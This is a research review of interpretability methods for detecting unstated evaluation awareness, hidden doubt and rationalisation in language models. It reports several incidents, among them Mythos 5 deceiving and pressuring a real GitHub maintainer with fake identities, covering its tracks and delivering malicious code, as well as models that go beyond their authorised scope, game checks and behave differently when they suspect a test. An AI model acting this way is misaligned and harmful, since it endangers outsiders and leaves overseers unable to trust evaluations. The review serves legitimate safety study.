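A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction *ĥ* is close to the original *h*. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

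FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions capture much of what is in an activation but not all of it.

This training doesn't check whether the descriptions are true, and they often contain invented details. For example, when one NLA was given a passage about Korean historical records, its description mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They based these findings on claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it, unlike claims about what the model was thinking.

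Researchers can test whether a description has captured something that affects a model's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the second copy convert both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change, which suggests that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers ran the same prompt on the public version of the model.

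### The template lens

The template lens (T-lens) scores activations against single words. It averages the activations that came just before a given word in a large collection of text to make a template for that word, then measures how closely a new activation resembles the template. If an activation from the middle of "the simulated internet" resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", the model may have been uncertain even though it didn't write that word. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a public template lens for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, so outsiders can try the method, though not on Claude.

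A related tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation changes the chance that the model will produce a particular word, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with NLAs on transcripts of Opus 4.6. The NLA had flagged some positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. When one flagged and one unflagged position are picked at random, the Jacobian lens gives the flagged one a higher score about 85% of the time. This agreement is reassuring because the two tools work quite differently, but both could be detecting the topic of testing rather than a belief about it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited reviewer expected the Jacobian lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

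### Signs of doubt in Mythos 5

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), Anthropic found that the NLA's descriptions indicated something real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text contained neither the word "real" nor any questioning of the environment's realism, so that the NLA couldn't simply be repeating what the model had written.

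For example, the agent called a Stripe checkout simulated in its trace, but the NLA's description has the agent confirming that a real Stripe checkout page had loaded. Another description refers to a cryptocurrency wallet as real and funded, while the model was assuming that the simulation would provide players with money.

"Real" is ambiguous. A "real" checkout page could be one outside the simulation, or one that loaded properly instead of showing an error. Even in a simulation, an agent needs to track which pages work. The NLA may also add its own bias. If Anthropic built it from a copy of Mythos 5, as the method prescribes, it might label a page real for the same reason that fresh copies of Mythos 5 labeled 79% of the tool results real, regardless of what the original model had concluded.

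Anthropic gives no comparison rate for the 19%. If the rate were the same in an exercise that really was sealed off, the finding would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

The T-lens result does have a control. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Even if the difference reflects real uncertainty, the model could have made an honest mistake, because a model that sincerely thinks it is *probably* in a simulation should have some doubt. The difference would be stronger evidence that the model was unsure than that it was insincere. Anthropic doesn't report whether the T-lens and the NLA showed doubt at the same actions. If they did, the two results would be more convincing together.

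### Signs of rationalisation

Anthropic also ran the NLA on Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. It examined 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and searched the NLA's output for descriptions of the model rationalising. It ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted a signal as stable if at least three runs showed it at ten or more tokens. It found a stable signal in 103 answers (4%). Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing".

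Anthropic points out that the phrase "building a justification for continuing" can be read innocently. The model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and would probably have gone on with the task afterwards, so the phrase fits the text whether or not the argument was sincere. Running the NLA five times helps to exclude made-up details that appear in only one run, but not a misleading description that it produces consistently.

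In the internal research model's original transcript, Anthropic found a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was still constructing reasons to carry on. Its written reasoning there already argued that careful, minimal use of someone else's cloud account was defensible. The NLA's description of this argument as a "euphemistic justification" adds a judgement but little information. Elsewhere in the model's reasoning, Anthropic found no sign of hidden doubt or of an unstated belief that the environment was real.

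The follow-up answers gave a similar result. In 210 of them, the research model said it would stop for a real target but carried on anyway, and ten of those (5%) had a stable signal. This time Anthropic compared them with answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signal in the answers where it stopped.

The comparison is sensible, but its strength depends on the number of answers, which Anthropic doesn't give. If the true rate were 10 in 210 in both groups, the chance of finding no signals among *n* answers would be

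(1 − 10/210)ⁿ.

For 15 answers, this chance is 48%, so finding none would mean very little. It takes 62 answers to bring it below 5%. The two groups also differ in what the model wrote. An answer in which the model decides to stop contains no argument for continuing, so even an NLA that only described the text would report no justification. Answers that argue *correctly* that a target is simulated would make a better comparison.

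The timing of a signal could also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Opus 4.6 silently replaced a calculator's wrong answer with its own. References to deception appeared in the NLA's descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. If a sign of rationalisation appeared before Mythos 5 began its argument, it would be harder to explain as a description of that argument.

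Anthropic calls all this evidence weak because NLAs can invent things and single-word scores are hard to interpret. It still gives the results some weight because the model's inconsistent answers to questions support the same conclusion. The low percentages don't show that doubt or rationalisation was rare. In a test where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, the NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the text did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even tokens next to the written suspicion often showed no sign of it.

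### Finding and changing test awareness

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing that representation, a method called steering. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three open models of about 32 billion parameters each in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*.

Abdelnabi and Salem first wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that were identical except that one named a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fictitious one, such as an address containing "mock". A language model read the resulting reasoning traces and picked out passages that discussed whether the request was a test, and others that only dealt with the request. Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe to separate the two kinds. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation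 by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the passage by the total. The probe correctly classified 93–95% of passages that weren't used to train it.

The probe's weights also define a direction, *m*, which the researchers used for steering. They found the 800 rows of the model's own weights that were most closely aligned with this direction, and changed each row *w* to

*w* + *αm*.

A positive *α* makes the model more likely to reason about being tested, and a negative one makes it less likely. The models were then given 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or "Test University", and scored on how often they made the tool call that would carry out the task.

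| Model | Steering | Traces that mention a test | Carried out task with real name | Carried out task with fictitious name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Away from awareness | 1% | 29% | 53% |
| QwQ | None | 18% | 36% | 70% |
| QwQ | Towards awareness | 58% | 56% | 85% |
| Qwen3 | Away from awareness | 6% | 42% | 68% |
| Qwen3 | None | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3 | Towards awareness | 45% | 22% | 42% |
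| Distill-Qwen | Away from awareness | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| Distill-Qwen | None | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Distill-Qwen | Towards awareness | 28% | 28% | 40% |

(The figures for traces come from the first set of requests.)

When the researchers made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more aware of tests, both models did more harm, as if they thought the consequences didn't count. Qwen3 did about twice as much harm when the researchers made it less aware, which suggests that suspecting a test had restrained it. So knowing that a model thinks it is being tested is not enough to predict whether it will behave better or worse.

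The Qwen3 result could have another cause. The researchers allowed edits up to five times larger when steering away from test awareness than towards it, and a large edit might also damage a model's safety training. Random edits of the same size would help to check this. The effect also depended on how the researchers measured harm. Steering made no significant difference on the original requests, where a language model judged whether the answer complied.

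For investigators of the Claude incidents, the probe's training data is a bigger problem. Abdelnabi and Salem trained it on passages where the models *wrote* about being tested. A probe trained this way on Mythos 5 might detect mentions of simulations, which are already visible in the trace, rather than what the model believed. It would be most useful on text that doesn't mention the subject.

In later work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 using the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt. The NLA detected more awareness of being tested when they steered towards it and less when they steered away, even on tests where the model never mentioned being tested. *Verbalizable Representations* reports the same pattern with the Jacobian lens. It also reports that removing representations of ideas like "fake"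 and "fictional" could bring out harmful behaviour that a model had not otherwise shown.

In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports reading the activations but not trying to change them. A natural next step would be to steer Mythos 5's activations towards "real" just before it published the package, without changing the transcript, and see whether it stopped. This would avoid the odd-looking line about a live host that Anthropic had to insert into a tool result.

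### If the model had convinced itself

If the tools had shown that every activation in the Mythos 5 transcript clearly indicated "simulated", that would be strong evidence against concealment, because a model that was hiding its knowledge should still represent the target as real somewhere. But it wouldn't show whether the model had made an honest mistake or reasoned with bias. A model that has talked itself into a conclusion may sincerely believe it, and its activations would then look the same as if it had weighed the evidence fairly.

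To tell these apart, investigators would have to look at how the representation changed over time. If it moved towards "real" whenever the model saw good evidence, and back towards "simulated" as soon as the evidence conflicted with the plan, that would suggest bias. Actions 81 and 82, where the model changed its stated view, would be an obvious place to start. Investigators would still have to compare the readings with what a fair reasoner should have concluded from the same evidence, which activations can't show.

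### Testing the tools on known beliefs

Investigators could trust these readings more if the tools had worked on models whose beliefs they already knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to such a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included fictional research about flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and it had learned to exploit those flaws without admitting it. Automated investigators with an NLA could discover the motive without seeing that data.

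This success has two weaknesses as a guide to the incidents. The NLA was built from the altered model, so it may have drawn on the fictional research in its own weights as well as on the activation it was given. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku would show how often it mentioned the motive when there was none. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs that read a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the motive, while others that read a later layer named some of the exploited flaws but not the motive.

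A test for the hacking incidents would need models that write the same sentence, "this is a simulation", for different known reasons. One group could work in a sealed exercise with good evidence that it was sealed. A second group could be trained to call real targets simulated, but would have to treat them differently from actual simulations, which would show that it could tell them apart. Training these models would be better than instructing them to pretend, because the NLA might just detect the instruction. A third group could learn to rationalise, as Howe and Carroll's small models did. Investigators would fix the layer and the threshold in advance, and whoever interpreted the readings shouldn't know which group a transcript came from.

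The more the two groups differ, the more a reading of "real" tells us about concealment. If "real" appeared at 19% of the relevant actions in the concealing group and 5% in the sincere group, each "real" reading would favour concealment by a factor of nearly four. If the sincere group's rate were 15%, the factor would be only about 1.3. Even a large difference might not carry over to Mythos 5, because a model deliberately trained to conceal its beliefs may represent them differently from one that learned to do so by accident.

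## Can a trace show whether a model thinks it is being tested?

Researchers have put far more work into the related question of whether a model thinks it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. A trace can reveal this awareness when the model writes something like "this looks like a benchmark". But models often recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model was unaware.

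### Stated awareness, unstated awareness and recognition when asked

A model's awareness of being tested is stated if it mentions the possibility of a test without prompting. It is unstated if the model recognises the test during the run but doesn't write about it. Both differ from the ability to tell tests from real use when asked, which a model can have without using it during a run.

To measure stated awareness, researchers usually have a language model search traces for remarks about tests. Souly and colleagues at AISI did this with Claude models working in a simulated research job at Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a pre-release Opus 4.5. They found no such remarks from GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning. Explicit remarks were much rarer in *Evaluation Awareness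 in Language Models* (2026), which found them in at most 0.2% of the 3,000 outputs it scored from each of six open models.

A model can write that it may be in a test without believing it. Souly and colleagues included hypothetical remarks in their count, and the models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that some models write that they are in a simulation even when real users have deployed them.

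A count of remarks combines two quantities:

share of runs with a remark = share in which the model recognises a test × share of those in which it says so.

Traces may mention testing less often because the model recognises fewer tests or because it mentions fewer of the tests it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of cases with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. If each model had recognised during the run exactly the tests it could identify afterwards, Opus 4.5 would have mentioned about 88% of the tests it recognised and Opus 4.6 about 5%. That assumption is too strong, but someone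 who read only the traces would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

### What asking can and can't show

Souly and colleagues asked a model in two ways whether a transcript came from a test. They either showed it two transcripts and had it choose the one more likely to be a test, or added a question at the end of a single transcript. For comparison, they used records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

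When the simulated tasks were ordinary coding jobs, the models did little better than chance at picking out the test, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But they could tell the sabotage tests from real use, often because the situations were sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, for example from an unconvincing tool result, from awareness that comes from the task itself. More realistic tools reduce only the first kind.

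A model's answer to whether it is being tested depends on how the question is worded. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an early report from 2025, compared 162 wordings and found that those that worked well for one model and dataset often didn't work well for another. A commenter later tried two of them on Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. With one, Sonnet 4 consistently called 94 of 100 prompts real. The other produced many more false alarms, even on plainly ordinary work.

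Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests that it might be. Even the style of a prompt can suggest a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), text in the style of AI researchers raised the probability of the answer "evaluation" by 13% to 27%, and telling the models that they were deployed did not make them answer otherwise.

### Looking for awareness that the model doesn't state

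Anthropic has tried to detect from a model's activations when it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview (its system card), gives the results for each turn of the behavioural tests.

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
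| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model's text showed awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns and its activations in 6.8%, so reading the text alone would have missed most of it. But the activations showed no clear sign of awareness in most of the turns where the model wrote about a test (0.8% of all turns, out of the 1.1%), so they may also miss many cases where it wrote nothing. Some of the 6.5% of turns flagged only by activations could also be false alarms, and there is no written remark to check them against.

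Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing check by building a model that signals when it thinks it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they think they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop writing about tests or the sign in its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a version told that it belonged to this family added the sign to 99.7% of its answers, while its reasoning mentioned a test question in 17%. In real conversations, it added the sign 14.8% of the time.

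The researchers used the sign as a label to test ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and models trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The researchers did not test the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used on the hacking incidents.

On two tests where the model acted as an agent, it gave the sign in only 6.3% and 0.4% of runs, even when its instructions said that this was an evaluation. It had apparently learned to give the sign mainly for exam-like questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about long agentic runs.

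### The realism win rate

Another approach is to measure how much a test looks like real use, without trying to find out what the tested model thought. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) does this with the realism win rate, a measure developed from AISI's paired comparisons. A judge model compares the test transcript with 25 or 30 real ones, one at a time, and picks which of the two is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

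In tests of cheating, an automated tester called Petri gave a model a bug to fix, with a check that it couldn't pass honestly, and told it not to change the check. When Petri made up all the details, its average win rate over 50 runs was 4.6%. When it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the rate was 32.8%, so the judge was still right about two thirds of the time.

A count of remarks falls if a model stops mentioning tests, but the win rate doesn't depend on what the model mentions. The win rate is also less affected by a judge that is too quick to suspect a test. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts for realism, it sometimes confidently labelled real work as a test. In a paired comparison, the judge has to choose one of the two transcripts even if it finds both suspicious.

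However, the choice of real transcripts can bias the result. If they are all routine coding, the judge can pick the more dramatic transcript as the test. When the researchers compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick harmful conversations as the tests. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real tools and prompts left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real tools and prompts raised it only to 19.3%.

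The measure also can't show what a model thought during a run, because the judge sees the whole transcript afterwards, alongside a real one. Making the cheating tests more realistic didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Either suspicion hadn't affected its behaviour much, or the improved tests were still too easy to recognise.

### When the prompt predicts more than the trace

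*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* tested whether remarks in traces can warn evaluators that a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. Six models each received 100 prompts that people had labelled as coming from evaluations and 100 labelled as coming from real use. Each model received the prompts with and without an added line saying that this was an evaluation.

The models refused 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often on the evaluation prompts, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six. It also appeared in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose traces were hidden. Remarks about evaluation in the visible traces did not reliably predict changes in refusal. Experiments with new prompts did not replicate an earlier result suggesting that Qwen3 refused more because it had noticed the test in its reasoning.

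The finding about traces is more convincing than the finding about prompts. Evaluation prompts include safety tests, which presumably contain more harmful requests, and a model should refuse those whether or not it suspects a test. The post acknowledges that length and formatting could also explain the difference. A fairer test would keep the request the same and change only the signs of a test, as Abdelnabi and Salem did with their paired requests. LessWrong, the forum the post was submitted to, rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with language models. The rejection isn't evidence against the data, but other researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

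The added line is better evidence because it leaves the request unchanged. In the first experiment, it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate on harmful requests by about 34 percentage points and raised Qwen3's by 22. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in the traces that accounted for the difference. On a broader set of prompts, the effects were in the same directions but shrank to about 7 and 5 points. The line had little effect on the other four models in the later experiments.

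### Better behaviour or worse

Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching, and so look safer in tests than it is. There is some causal evidence for this. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a model that took more covert actions after reasoning about evaluation was removed from its trace. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing such reasoning had small effects at most.

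A recent Claude model seems to respond strongly to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that gave models an obvious chance to cheat, and added one sentence at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task. The added sentence also hints at what the evaluator is looking for, so Fable 5.2 may have taken it as a warning against cheating.

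A model may instead behave worse because it thinks the scenario isn't real. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined this in Gemini. It used 400 runs of office tasks that conflict with ethics, 60 of a number-guessing game in which the model could look up the answer, and 100 of a story in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. One language-model judge rated whether the model behaved ethically. Another read the full raw reasoning and scored, from 0 to 5, how far the model treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as. A score of 2 or more counted as clear awareness.

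Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in the runs with clear awareness as it did overall. The researchers then sorted those runs by what the model thought the scenario was.

| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to trick it into breaking rules | It avoided them |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
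| A simulation or role play | More |

In one trace from the blackmail story, the model called the set-up a classic puzzle and reasoned, "The 'solution' to this puzzle is undeniably blackmailing Kyle." In other traces, it called the scenarios CTF challenges. Most of Gemini's clearly aware runs were in the ethics-test and puzzle groups, so the results for traps and simulations rest on fewer runs. The ethics judge was told to excuse actions that fitted a plausible reading of the task. This should have lowered the rate for runs where Gemini saw a puzzle, which makes their higher rate more notable.

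Google DeepMind does not claim that interpreting the task as a puzzle caused the behaviour. A model already inclined to take a shortcut might call the task a puzzle to justify it. The researchers thought this unlikely because evaluators grade actions, so the model has little to gain from putting an excuse in its hidden reasoning. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate concealment, but the model's reasoning could still be biased without any intent to mislead evaluators.

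One reader objected that training on difficult tasks, and not just confusion about a test's purpose, can explain how such models behave. The reader thought this training gives a model such a strong habit of looking for the winning move that it can override clear signs of an ethics test. In another experiment, researchers told a model more and more emphatically not to exploit a planted hint, but it still sometimes did, and it argued that the threat to check its reasoning was a bluff. The reader also mentioned a Claude model that called a business game a simulation before acting unethically, but never committed insurance fraud when the game allowed it. If the model had acted unethically only because it thought the game was unreal, fraud should have seemed harmless too.

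The reply was that telling Gemini it was in an alignment test easily eliminated its unethical actions in these three settings, so its interpretation of the situation does seem to matter. However, telling it not to cheat did not fully stop it from cheating at the number game. The two explanations are compatible, because a habit learned in training could be what makes Gemini see these situations as puzzles. The reader suggested checking whether models increasingly mistake ethics tests for puzzles as training on difficult tasks continues, as they should if that training causes the habit.

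Abdelnabi and Salem also found effects in both directions in their steering experiments. So an evaluator who finds a remark about a test can't tell from it alone whether the result makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### What recent system cards report

Developers now routinely report evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, described awareness and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized".

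By November, Anthropic was scoring each transcript of its automated behavioural tests from 1 to 10, using evidence from inside the model. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

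cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. This is a serious gap, because the choice in question could be to refuse a suspicious request or to take a shortcut that seems harmless in a test. The figure also depends on tools of a kind that did poorly in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, though Anthropic's combination of them may work better.

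OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader category called metagaming, which covers a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model can reason this way without asking whether its situation is real. OpenAI warns elsewhere that metagaming may not stay visible in traces as training continues. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider that lack alongside the findings on awareness.

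### Why a hacking test is a special case

Most of these measures check whether a model has noticed something that the evaluator hoped to hide. The instructions in a cyber evaluation usually describe it as an exercise, so a search for remarks about tests would flag nearly every run, including good ones. Claude correctly called its task a CTF, while Gemini wrongly applied that label to an ethics scenario.

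The model has to work out whether each target belongs to the exercise. Opus 4.7 correctly believed it was being tested, but it was wrong to think the company it attacked was part of the test. Knowing it is in a test supports that conclusion only if the model can reach nothing outside the exercise. With a live internet connection, nearly every machine it can reach belongs to someone else, however certain it is that it is being tested. A measure of evaluation awareness would give the same high score to two models equally sure they were being tested, even if one attacked only its assigned target and the other attacked systems outside the exercise.

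Investigators therefore have to ask about particular targets, as Anthropic and AISI did when they interrupted Mythos 5. They could also adapt the paired comparison by showing a model one page from a cyber range and one from a live website. This would add the control that was missing when Anthropic showed tool results to fresh copies of the model.

A model in a hacking test can still be unsure what the evaluator is measuring. It may think that only the flag counts, or suspect that staying in scope matters too. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether models stay in scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI hid a second flag in the evaluation software around some very hard ExploitGym tasks. Astra never tried to take it, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*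 points out that the model reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Astra may have left the second flag alone partly because it correctly guessed the purpose of the test.

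## What does it show when a model does harm and says the target is simulated?

GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target in OpenAI's test, but it did much worse in a set of simulated hacking exercises that AISI built. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 32% of runs. In 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, because a language model was inventing them. The attacks couldn't hurt anyone, so it isn't obvious what they show about how Astra would treat real people. That question mattered to AISI, which built the exercises after Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real person in an earlier test while calling its targets simulated.

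### The attack on a software maintainer

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence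 of real-world harm, though it wrote that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases.

Anthropic's models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration, but in this case AISI had opened the connection on purpose. The system prompt told the model that it was in a CTF competition and could install extra software, and didn't claim that there was no internet access. Mythos 5 therefore had less excuse than in the PyPI incident, where the evaluators had given it a false premise. The task also had a stated scope. According to the model's own compaction summary, the task named three networks to attack and a few systems that were off limits.

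AISI accepted part of the blame. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it thought models with safety training wouldn't need those instructions. The misconfigured prompts that made the task look unsolvable may also have contributed to some agents' behavior. But in some runs, an agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

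In its August report, AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional; its analysis so far presented "a mixed picture". Much of the behaviour fits either possibility. Inventing identities and covering up a failed attempt would be fraud against a real maintainer but an ordinary part of an exercise with a fictional one. Hiding things from AISI itself would have been more revealing, because the evaluator isn't a character in the exercise.

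The summarised trace could also have misled investigators into thinking that Mythos 5 had moral objections, because it contained a refusal to continue with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusal came from the separate model that shortens the reasoning, not from Mythos 5. When they replayed the incident with summarised traces, they found such refusals in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model.

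### Replaying the attack with other models

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task from edited summaries and had a language model invent the tool results. Mythos 5 attacked no matter how many facts they added to show that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They repeated the experiment on other models, running each of ten models 225 times. The models continued the attack, or prepared to, in 42% of all runs. In the other runs, they typically left in place whatever Mythos 5 had already done to the maintainer.

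Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked even though they answered that it would harm real people.

A model may have evidence in its context that it is hurting someone and not think about it until a question brings it up. The traces suggest that this was common. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, carelessness explains the attack at least as well as a knowing decision to do harm.

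When the models did consider harm, they often then said the target was simulated. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a discussion was public and that one participant was real, but decided that the setting was "presumably staged". Opus 5 was more even-handed, listing evidence for and against the maintainer being part of the exercise, including that a related project belonged to a real person. It then investigated further, concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked.

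The edits make the result harder to interpret. According to the fully edited summary, the attack would affect real people and wouldn't lead to the flag. A model willing to trade a stranger's safety for the flag would have had no reason to continue. But the summary still included the attack in its ranked list of next steps. Mythos 5 was therefore reading notes that contained both a plan and reasons to consider it useless and forbidden, and it may have been following the plan out of habit. The contradiction doesn't excuse Mythos 5, since Opus 5.5 read the same notes and never attacked.

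Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would explain why the model gave good answers and then behaved badly, but they had no access to the details of its training and couldn't test the idea.

### Bad reasons for calling someone simulated

The strongest evidence of bias comes from the reasons that Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Besides the arguments from the CLAUDE.md file and from the exercise having to be solvable, it used these:

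| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real programmers use them and say so |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model found the project by searching for that theme |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger | 17% | It assumes that the exercise called for this attack |
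| The year is 2026 | 12% | The model was released in 2026 |
| Someone has posted about a problem on the project's page | 2% | Mythos 5 wrote the post |

The most worrying argument is that an exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger. Mythos 5 knew that attacking an uninvolved person would be wrong. That should have stopped it, but it instead concluded that its target couldn't be uninvolved and that the attack was therefore harmless. Teaching a model more firmly not to attack strangers might not help if it reasons this way, because becoming more certain that nobody would ask it to hurt a stranger would also make it more certain that its target isn't one.

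A model could also make these mistakes because it weighs evidence poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues reject this explanation because Mythos 5 made more of the mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did. The other models used bad arguments too, and three Claude models favoured much the same ones, but at different rates. All of these models seem to produce the arguments readily, and Mythos 5 seems to have been the least likely to question them.

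### A hundred invented exercises

A replay only tests models in one situation, which Mythos 5 had created, so AISI also wrote 100 different scenarios. Each had a hacking task, an authorised target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Opus 5, simulated the rest of the world. AISI recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to them.

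| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its trace when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
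| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

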